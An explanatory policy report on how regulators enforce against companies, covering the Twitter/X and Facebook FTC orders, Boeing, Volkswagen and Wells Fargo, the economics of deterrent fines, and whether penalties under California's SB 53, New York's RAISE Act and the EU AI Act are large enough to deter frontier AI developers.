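Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and quickly laid off about half its staff. In November the company's heads of privacy, information security and compliance all resigned, and the FTC said publicly that it was following events with deep concern. It then began demanding information from Twitter. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee counted more than 350 requests in about three months, including one for the names of journalists to whom Musk had given access to internal records, and called this harassment. The FTC replied that it was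 checking whether a company that had lost so many employees could still protect its users' data.

In July 2023 the company, by then called X, asked a federal court in California to end or change the 2022 order and to block the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. X alleged that FTC staff had pressured its assessor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young, to reach critical findings. The government denied acting improperly. In November a magistrate judge rejected X's request and held that he had no power to change the FTC's order. The D.C. Circuit later took a different view of Facebook's similar two-part settlement.

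X then waited for a friendlier FTC. On 15 May 2026, it petitioned the agency to cancel the order, according to Budington (2026) in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to the FTC's (2026) summary in its request for public comments, X argues that the order binds a company that no longer exists, that everyone responsible for the violations has left, and that compliance needlessly costs it millions of dollars. X also argues that the order diverts engineers from artificial intelligence, because X belongs to the same group of companies as Musk's AI developer, xAI. If the FTC will not cancel the order, X wants it to expire at the end of 2026.

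X's argument that Twitter no longer exists is weak. FTC orders routinely cover new names and owners. Facebook's 2012 order, for instance, binds its "successors and assigns" and requires notice of a name change. In a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), three senators warned that any company could escape oversight by rebranding if the FTC accepted X's reasoning. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) said ending the order would look like another political pardon for a business connected to the Trump administration.

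Twelve states led by Iowa backed X's petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026), and TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that has long criticised the FTC, saw merit in many of X's arguments. A more general objection is that twenty years is too long for any technology company. Villafranco (2026), in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, a comment for the law firm Kelley Drye, notes that the FTC has not seriously reconsidered this default in decades. Swift (2026), in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders*, predicts that if X wins, other large technology companies would probably ask for the same relief.

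The petition still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. The FTC can grant it without asking a judge, unless a court applies the D.C. Circuit's reasoning to X's order. Requiring a judge's approval can change the outcome. In September 2026 the FTC and TikTok agreed to end an earlier consent decree over children's privacy, but a federal judge refused to approve the deal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

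### How far the orders worked

Critics who think the orders failed have strong evidence. According to the government, both companies broke their orders for years, and the assessments did not stop them. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, argues that the FTC lacks the resources to administer its orders properly and can act only after a company has violated users' privacy. The group wants Congress to pass a general privacy law instead.

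Defenders of the orders point to the penalties. Without the 2012 order, the FTC could not have obtained a $5 billion civil penalty from Facebook for ordinary deception, however serious the Cambridge Analytica affair was. Twitter's $150 million penalty depended on the 2011 order in the same way. The penalties are an achievement, but the orders are mostly a way around a gap in federal law, and states that can fine companies for a first violation do not need them.

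In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's unfair practices law 43 million times in connection with the Cambridge Analytica affair. In October a judge set the total penalty at $25 billion, five times what the FTC had obtained for the whole country (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). That is about $580 per violation, while the law allows up to $5,000. Meta had argued that the state had proved no harm and that the penalty should be between $345 million and $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*.

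Facebook's history gives some reason to think that the design of an order matters. Its first assessor relied on a weak form of review and approved the programme, while the assessor under the stricter 2020 order reported deficiencies. But the company, the people doing the assessments and the level of public attention had also changed, so the new rules may not fully explain the difference. No one can observe how Facebook would have treated its users without an order.

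The best evidence that an order changed what employees did comes from Twitter. In a February 2024 letter to Congress, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote that Musk had told staff to give outside journalists full access to the company's systems. According to Khan, experienced security employees worried that this would expose users' private information and break the FTC's order, so they arranged for colleagues to search the systems on the journalists' behalf instead. Khan had an interest in showing that the order worked, but her account suggests that an order can help by giving employees a legal reason to resist an instruction from the company's owner.

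## Outside monitors and growth limits at Boeing, Wells Fargo and Volkswagen

The assessors examined Facebook and Twitter once every two years. A monitor is usually a stronger check. Monitors are outside people or firms that verify compliance with a settlement and report to the authority. They spend years inside a company with their own staff, questioning employees and testing records. Authorities can also limit a company's growth until it has fixed the problem.

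American prosecutors often impose monitors through deferred prosecution agreements. The company typically admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms over about three years. Prosecutors alone decide whether it has done enough for them to drop the charge, and judges have very little power over the terms.

### Boeing's agreement without a monitor

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The company wanted regulators to let pilots of the older model switch to the MAX after a few hours of training on a tablet, because simulator training would have cost airlines far more.

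The group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that set training requirements provisionally agreed. It believed MCAS operated only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, but Boeing had since extended the software to almost all flying speeds, including those around takeoff and landing. In the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots discovered this in November 2016 and hid it from the training group. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

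In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and deferred the case for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total, to the government as a criminal penalty.

The agreement did not require a monitor. According to JD Supra (2021), prosecutors thought that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not assisted it. They also noted that other employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change to MCAS, and that Boeing had already improved its controls. Boeing therefore reported on its own progress every three months.

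On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's workers had removed the plug in the factory and put it back without four bolts. Boeing could find no record of the removal. Passengers' injury claims have led to more than a dozen lawsuits in Washington State, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*.

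In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to extend its anti-fraud programme to manufacturing. Boeing relies on factory records when it certifies to the FAA that each new aircraft is airworthy. The department found that employees had repeatedly broken the rule on recording removed parts, and that workers in South Carolina had stamped unfinished work on the 787 as complete. Senior executives had prioritised moving aircraft through the factory over doing the work in the right order. The department also credited Boeing with considerable improvements to its compliance programme.

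A monitor might still have overlooked the four missing bolts, because monitors in fraud cases check compliance systems and do not normally inspect aircraft. But a monitor who tested the records behind Boeing's statements to the FAA would have had good reason to examine the removal records.

Prosecutors rarely declare a breach. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, compared Boeing with the telecoms company Ericsson, which had breached a 2019 agreement by withholding information from prosecutors. Ericsson pleaded guilty and paid nearly $207 million more, according to Compliance Week's *All Deferred Prosecution Agreement articles*. It is much easier to dispute whether a compliance programme is good enough than whether a company handed over documents, and Boeing hinted in court that it could contest the finding.

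### The rejected plea deal and the dismissal

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second $243.6 million penalty, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor during three years of probation. Boeing could not use attorney-client privilege to keep information from the monitor, Manufacturing Dive reported. Boeing would strike one of six candidates for monitor, and prosecutors would choose from the rest.

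Judge Reed O'Connor, a federal trial judge in Texas, rejected the plea deal in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2024). The deal committed prosecutors to "diversity and inclusion" in choosing the monitor, and he did not believe their assurance that they would ignore race. He also objected that the monitor would answer only to prosecutors, whose three years of supervision had already failed. The deal would also have barred him from treating Boeing's refusal to follow the monitor's recommendations as a breach of probation.

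In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing and to accept a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. This left Boeing with less supervision than it would have had under the deal O'Connor rejected. Boeing still had to pay the $243.6 million, about 32 hours of its 2024 revenue, and invest $455 million. It also agreed to pay the families another $444.5 million.

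Boeing proposes the consultant, and prosecutors can reject the candidate only for inadequate qualifications or ties to the company. The consultant may not review Boeing's engineering or manufacturing decisions, and Boeing can decline any recommendation if it gives prosecutors its reasons. The consultant's reports are confidential unless prosecutors decide otherwise or the law requires disclosure. The consultant still has some independence, including a duty to report suspected crimes directly to prosecutors.

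O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". Prosecutors had argued that they might lose at trial, and a jury had acquitted one of the technical pilots in 2022. O'Connor called their argument "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession, according to *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy article by the families' lawyer. But he concluded that he could not refuse a dismissal only because he thought it was against the public interest.

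Some families appealed the dismissal. Boeing's lawyer replied that more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, and its decision took effect on 18 June. As of late July, the Justice Department's public case record, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, listed no further appeal. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

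### Volkswagen's monitor

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three federal crimes, including obstruction of justice. It received a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and three years' probation, and had to accept a monitor. Prosecutors pursued individual employees separately.

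The Justice Department had the final say on the monitor and chose Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general. Volkswagen paid for his work. He had to assess whether the company's controls could prevent and detect fraud and environmental violations, and recommend improvements. Volkswagen had to give him access to its documents, sites and employees, but it could still invoke legal privilege and German privacy law.

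Thompson also served as auditor under Volkswagen's civil consent decree with the federal government and California. The decree required the company to separate the employees who tested cars from those who developed them, and to have outsiders measure the emissions of new models on the road. Road tests measure what cars emit, which a review of compliance procedures cannot do.

Thompson's reports to prosecutors were confidential, but the consent decree also required a public report every year. In the first public report, in 2018, he objected to how Volkswagen had cited privacy and legal privilege to withhold information. In September 2020 he certified that the company's compliance programme was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations, and the monitorship ended. Outsiders cannot fully check his conclusion because they have never seen most of the evidence behind it.

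### Whether monitored companies reoffend

Researchers cannot yet tell whether monitors or deferred prosecution agreements prevent further crimes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its agreements worked. Later academic studies mostly described the agreements' terms. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett collected 255 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2012 for his book *Too Big to Jail* (2014), and only about a quarter required a monitor. The monitored companies are therefore few, and they are spread across very different industries and crimes.

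The best-known official figure comes from Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, who said in October 2021 that 10 to 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This is a share of settlements, though it is often mistaken for the share of companies that reoffend. If 15 of 100 settling companies had settled before, the reoffending rate would be 3 percent if 500 companies had earlier settlements and 30 percent if only 50 did. The figure also leaves out undetected crimes.

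Comparing companies with and without monitors would not settle whether monitors help, either. Prosecutors tend to impose monitors on the companies they trust least, so monitored companies could reoffend more often even if monitors help. Monitors may also uncover violations that would otherwise stay hidden. Ericsson breached its agreement despite having a monitor, but one company is too few to generalize from.

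Counting new offences by the date of the fine can also mislead. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €500 million for colluding with other carmakers over emissions technology. The fine came soon after the monitor left, but the collusion took place between 2009 and 2014, before he arrived.

Researchers could do better work if they could read what monitors found. The law professor Veronica Root Martinez argued in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) for publishing more about the results of monitorships. Companies object that they would be less candid with a monitor if competitors and opponents in court could read the monitor's reports. This is a reasonable objection to publishing everything immediately, but a much weaker one to publishing a summary some years later.

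Cost is the other main objection to monitors. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division told prosecutors to cap monitors' fees and to weigh a monitor's expected benefits against the expense. Prosecutors have almost no data on those benefits.

### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' permission, often to meet aggressive sales targets. Abuses in the bank's car loan and mortgage businesses then came to light. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, issued a consent order that stopped Wells Fargo from growing. Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* (2018) called the action unprecedented.

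The cap held Wells Fargo's total assets to their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Loans count as assets, so once the bank reached the limit, it could keep lending but had to shrink one part of its business to expand another. The Federal Reserve averaged assets over two quarters, which allowed brief increases.

The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk. The bank had no effective company-wide system for managing risk, so serious problems did not reach the board. To have the cap on its growth lifted, Wells Fargo had to build such a system, strengthen the board's oversight and pass an outside review. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them that year. Regulators later penalised several former executives personally.

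On the night of the announcement, chief executive Tim Sloan sounded hopeful about meeting the conditions, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*. But the cap lasted more than seven years. The House Financial Services Committee (2020) found that the bank had repeatedly submitted materially incomplete plans despite consistent feedback from the regulator's staff.

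The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted Wells Fargo's growth cap in June 2025, after checking the outside review and making its own assessment. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) decided, after another outside review, that the improvements were effective. Keeping the order in force after the cap ended gave the regulator time to see whether the improvements lasted.

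Estimates of the cap's cost to Wells Fargo vary widely because nobody knows how fast the bank would have grown without it. Levitt, in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, reported that by one measure the cap had cost the bank more than $36 billion in profits over seven years. At that rate, about $430 million a month, the bank would have lost as much as Boeing's 2025 penalty roughly every 17 days.

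Wells Fargo also lost more than $200 billion in market value between the start of the cap and the summer of 2020, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*. Much of that loss came during the pandemic, which also hurt other banks, so it is a poor measure of the cap's cost. The bank's finance chief estimated that the 18 percent fall in net interest income in the second quarter of 2020 might have been half as large without the cap.

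### How the three arrangements compare

All three companies paid for their own outside reviewers. The consequences of failing a review differed much more.

| | Boeing, 2025 agreement | Volkswagen, 2017 plea | Wells Fargo, 2018 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the outsider | Boeing proposed, prosecutors approved | The Justice Department had the final choice | The bank, subject to the Federal Reserve's approval |
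| Who paid | Boeing | Volkswagen | Wells Fargo |
| What the public could read | The agreement, but not the consultant's reports | The plea and yearly audits under the civil decree, but not reports to prosecutors | The order and the decisions to end it, but not the outside reviews |
| What failure could cost | An extension of up to a year, or prosecution | A return to court for breaking probation | More months under the cap |

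Prosecutors can punish Boeing for a breach only by reopening a case they have already chosen to drop. The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's growth, by contrast, stayed in place without further action until the bank satisfied the regulator, so delay hurt the bank.

### Why a growth limit works differently from a fine

Suppose a regulator fines Marlow, the fictional chatbot company, $50 million for keeping children's conversations. Marlow can repair its systems in two years for $10 million or in one year for $25 million. The fine is the same either way, so Marlow's total cost is $60 million with the slow repair and $75 million with the fast one. Marlow has a reason to hurry only if it fears another penalty.

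Suppose the regulator instead bars Marlow from adding users until an outside reviewer approves the repairs, which costs Marlow $2 million a month in lost profits. Including those lost profits, the slow repair takes 24 months and costs $58 million, while the fast one costs $49 million. In general, if Marlow spends *s* on repairs that take *T(s)* months, and each month under the limit costs *c*, its total cost is *s + cT(s)*. It should keep spending until another dollar on repairs saves less than a dollar of lost profits. A one-off fine adds the same amount whatever Marlow spends, so it does not affect how much Marlow should spend on repairs.

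With a growth limit, the regulator also doesn't have to guess how large a fine would make repairs worthwhile for the company. But the limit works only on a company that could otherwise grow. In late 2023, when demand for loans was weak, Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said that the cap was "not a material limitation" at the time, but that it had been one before and would be again (Bloomberg News' *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*).

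A growth cap can also hurt a company's customers. Early in the pandemic, the Federal Reserve eased the cap on Wells Fargo so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses, as Banking Dive reported. A company whose product many people need can expect similar exceptions, which weaken the pressure on it to finish fixing its problems.

The limit also needs a regulator that can tell whether a company has fixed its problems or only produced paperwork. The Federal Reserve already supervised Wells Fargo closely, and the bank had consented to the order. The FTC had neither advantage when it proposed its pause on Meta's new products.

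## How fines are set and when they should deter

The prospect of a fine may deter a company from breaking the law, even though a one-off fine does not make it repair its systems any faster. The usual account of this deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, and economists have since applied it to companies.

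### The deterrence formula

Suppose a company would gain *g* by breaking a rule. The chance that it will have to pay a fine is *p*, and the fine is *F*, so the penalty it should expect is *pF*. A company that cares only about its average profit will obey the rule when

*pF > g*, which is the same as *F > g/p*.

If Marlow, the fictional chatbot company, could make $1 million by keeping children's conversations and had a one-in-ten chance of paying a fine, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter it. A fine equal to the gain would at most cancel it, and only if Marlow were certain to be caught.

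The argument that fines deter companies therefore has four premises:

1. The company weighs its gain from a violation against the penalty it expects.
2. The fine can exceed the gain divided by the chance of a penalty.
3. The people who make the decision feel the cost.
4. The company will still exist, and have enough money, when it has to pay.

Becker asked how much enforcement would minimise society's total losses, including the cost of catching and punishing offenders, and how many offences a society should permit. On this view, a fine should reflect the harm a violation does, so that companies break a rule only when they gain more than everyone else loses. That may be sensible for parking rules, but legislators presumably want every company to comply with a safeguard against mass casualties. The formula above gives the minimum fine needed for that.

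### Whether companies weigh the penalty

The best-known evidence against the first premise comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private centres over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and kept the other four as a control group.

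Parents who came ten or more minutes late had to pay a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time), on top of a monthly fee of about $380. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, without giving a reason.

| Average late pickups per centre each week | Before the fine | With the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
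| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled at the centres with a fine and did not fall when the fine ended. A fine this small might well have had no effect, but Becker's formula does not explain why lateness would become more common.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually impose a serious penalty, such as expelling their child. The fine gave them reason to think nothing worse would happen. If so, the penalty parents expected fell, and their behaviour fits Becker's formula after all.

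Later research casts doubt on how general the result is. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studies Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The French fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could eventually exclude a child. Officials had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff, so it is hard to tell which of these features mattered.

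In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in an online survey. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine. This is weaker evidence than the Haifa study, because people may not behave as they predict.

Companies probably resemble Becker's calculating offender more than parents do, since they employ people to estimate costs and legal risks. Corporate budgets have no close equivalent to the guilt a parent feels towards a teacher. But the information effect could easily apply to companies. A developer unsure what regulators might do to it could become less careful after learning that the maximum fine is small.

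A company also cannot weigh the penalty for a violation it does not foresee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft helped to fund, argues that regulation assumes companies can predict and control the risks they create. AI agents make prediction and control harder because they choose how to reach a goal. The paper mainly concerns companies that use AI, and it acknowledges that developers know more about their models' limitations. The objection is also weaker when a developer skips a safety test to save money, because managers know they are skipping it even if they cannot predict what the model will do.

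### Whether the fine can be large enough

Nobody knows the true chance of a penalty, because nobody can count the violations that authorities never discover. Deterrence depends on what the company believes the chance to be. Managers who think they will get away with a violation will ignore even a very large fine.

In the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling the fine. Doubling the fine costs the government almost nothing, while doubling the chance may require many more investigators, so governments have an incentive to rely on rare, very large fines. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly thought offenders responded more to the chance of punishment than to its severity.

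Statutes also cap fines, and judges are reluctant to impose penalties far out of proportion to the harm, as in the Reader's Digest case. The formula sets a fine large enough to make up for violations that went undetected, but a judge looks at the violation in court. The fine will therefore seem more excessive to the judge when the chance of detection is lower.

AI companies' safety work is especially hard to observe from outside. California and New York therefore require developers to report serious incidents themselves, and California also protects employees who report violations to the attorney general. These rules should make penalties more likely. But California fines a developer at most $1 million for failing to report an incident, so a developer that expected a truthful report to cost it far more in lawsuits would have a financial reason to stay silent.

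### Whether the right people pay, and whether the company can

The company pays the fine, so its shareholders bear most of the cost. An executive whose bonus depends on releasing a model this year may be barely affected by a fine imposed after they have left. This is the main argument for also penalising executives personally.

The fourth premise fails when the fine is more than the company can pay. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so raising the fine beyond that point adds no deterrence. If a company's assets are worth *A* and the probability of being fined is *p*, its expected loss cannot exceed *pA*.

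Liability deters less when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose an AI developer with assets of $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, for an expected damage of $1 billion. The developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, even if it is certain to be held liable. A safeguard that cost $200 million and removed the risk would be a bad investment for the developer, even though it would prevent $1 billion in expected damage.

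Imprisoning executives is one response to this problem. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between fines and prison as one of the basic questions of enforcement. Economists generally prefer to use fines as far as possible before turning to prison, because prisons are expensive.

Authorities can also fine a company for skipping the safeguard, without waiting for a disaster, and the new AI laws in California, New York and the EU all allow this. To deter, the fine then only has to exceed the money saved divided by the chance of a penalty, an amount a large developer can usually afford. But the violation is less likely to be detected, because a skipped safeguard that has not yet hurt anyone leaves no victims to complain.

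### Three ways of sizing a fine

American law usually sets a **fixed maximum fine per violation**, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation, such as each letter sent or each day of disobedience. This can produce very large fines when a company wrongs many customers individually, as in New Mexico's case against Meta, but it works poorly when a single decision creates a single large risk.

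European laws usually cap fines at **a share of worldwide turnover**, so the maximum rises with the company's size. Lawfare calculated that 3 percent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Regulators can easily verify turnover from published accounts, and they don't have to argue about the number of violations. But turnover measures neither the harm done nor the company's gain. It also works poorly for a young AI company that spends billions on training models before it earns much.

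**A multiple of the gain** comes closest to Becker's formula, because the right multiple is one divided by the chance of a penalty. American federal criminal law allows a fine of up to twice the offender's gain or the victims' loss. Twice the gain is enough only if the chance of a penalty is above 50 percent. The gain can also be hard to prove. It is fairly clear when a bribe wins a contract, but largely guesswork when a company releases a model two months early.

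A California bill proposed a fourth measure in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have capped penalties at 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. The governor vetoed the bill.

### The current rules for AI developers

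California then passed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI. Its penalties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

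*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of violation: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's safety practices, failing to report a serious incident, and failing to follow the company's own published safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, a thousandth of that property damage threshold.

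SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a court will eventually have to decide whether a developer that ignores its framework for a year has committed one violation or 365. The developer also writes the framework and can drop an expensive safeguard if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A large fine for breaking the framework could therefore encourage companies to promise less.

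New York's RAISE Act has almost the same list of violations, but fines rise to $3 million for each violation after the first. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the original maximums as $10 million and $30 million. Developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

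The EU AI Act has separate fines for AI systems and for the general-purpose models behind them. Article 99 covers systems, such as a program that screens job applicants. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices such as social scoring, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other violations, according to Complaix's *EU AI Act fines, explained* (2026). The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small businesses.

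Under Article 101, only the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models. The limit is again €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. Article 101 requires the Commission to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and what the developer had promised under a code of practice. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

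| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, article 99 | EU, article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most others | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Who acts | State attorney general | State attorney general | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | European Commission |
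| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Changes in 2026 | None to the maximum | Amendments cut the maximums | New AI Office powers; lower limits for some mid-sized companies | New procedure for fines |

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendments postpone most rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, so authorities cannot yet fine anyone for breaking them. They also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot.

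The AI Office gained the power to impose a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that defies one of its decisions about such a system or breaks a binding commitment, under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026). The penalty works more like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth than like an ordinary fine, because it continues until the company complies. For a company with annual turnover of $30 billion, it could reach about $4.1 million a day.

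The European Commission's enforcement powers over models that were on the market before August 2025 start in August 2027, a year later than for newer models, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For newer models, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings, which could cost a developer much more than a fine.

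The American laws also face political risk. New York passed the RAISE Act shortly after a White House executive order aimed at curbing such state laws (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer with annual turnover of $30 billion has promised in its published framework to run safety tests before releasing any model. Skipping the tests would save it $200 million, and its lawyers put the chance of a penalty at 25 percent. By Becker's formula, the fine must exceed $200 million divided by 0.25, or $800 million, to deter the developer from skipping them.

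Under American law, the fine depends on how many violations the court counts. Suppose the developer skips the tests for five models, publishes a misleading report about each of them, and submits four misleading quarterly summaries of its risks. If the court counted each of these separately, it would find 14 violations.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected penalty at 25% | More than the $200 million saved? |
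|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1 violation | $1 million | $250,000 | No |
| California, 14 violations | $14 million | $3.5 million | No |
| New York, 14 violations | $40 million | $10 million | No |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $900 million | $225 million | Yes |

It would take more than 800 violations in California, or 268 in New York, for fines to make the tests worthwhile for the developer. Even if a California court counted each day as a violation, the developer would have to break its framework for more than two years to reach that number. Restoring the original $10 million maximum would cut the number needed in California to just over 80, still far above any likely count.

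The fines in these two laws are therefore much too small to deter a large developer from a profitable violation. They could still have some effect, because a finding that a company lied about its safety tests would damage its reputation and help anyone suing it. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place.

The European maximum is just large enough to deter the developer. The Commission would have to impose at least 89 percent of it, though it has good reason to reserve the highest fines for the worst cases. If the developer put the chance of a penalty below about 22 percent, even the full $900 million would be too little. The Commission could not fine a developer $800 million if its turnover were less than about $26.7 billion. A developer with turnover of $2 billion could owe at most $60 million, although its tests might cost as much as the larger developer's.

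Delay weakens the fine further. The developer saves the $200 million now, while an investigation and appeals might take five years. If it discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, a $900 million fine in five years is equivalent to $559 million today, and a 25 percent chance of paying that is worth about $140 million, so skipping the tests would be profitable again. To deter the developer, the Commission would have to reach a decision faster, find violations more often, or persuade the developer that it might also block the model.

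## What large fines have changed in practice

A company can contest a fine for years after a regulator announces it, and some companies never pay. The longest record of this comes from Europe, where national authorities have been able to fine companies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018.

### Europe's privacy fines

Authorities in the European Economic Area and the UK had announced GDPR fines totalling €7.1 billion by 10 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Ireland, where many American technology firms have their European base, imposed €4.04 billion of this, or 57 percent, including eight of the ten largest fines. The largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, equalled about four days of the company's 2022 revenue.

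Companies have paid far less than these totals suggest. The law firm DLA Piper counts announced fines and notes that companies have overturned some of them on appeal. Its total includes a €746 million fine on Amazon that a court annulled two months after the count. Ireland has since fined Google €403 million, as Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reported in September.

The best-known estimate of how much Ireland has collected comes from noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has filed many complaints against technology companies and is a harsh critic of the Irish regulator. In September 2025 it estimated that Ireland had collected 0.6 percent of its fines, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). That would be roughly €24 million out of about €4 billion. Courts may still uphold many of the fines now under appeal, but the delay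 alone makes them cheaper for the companies.

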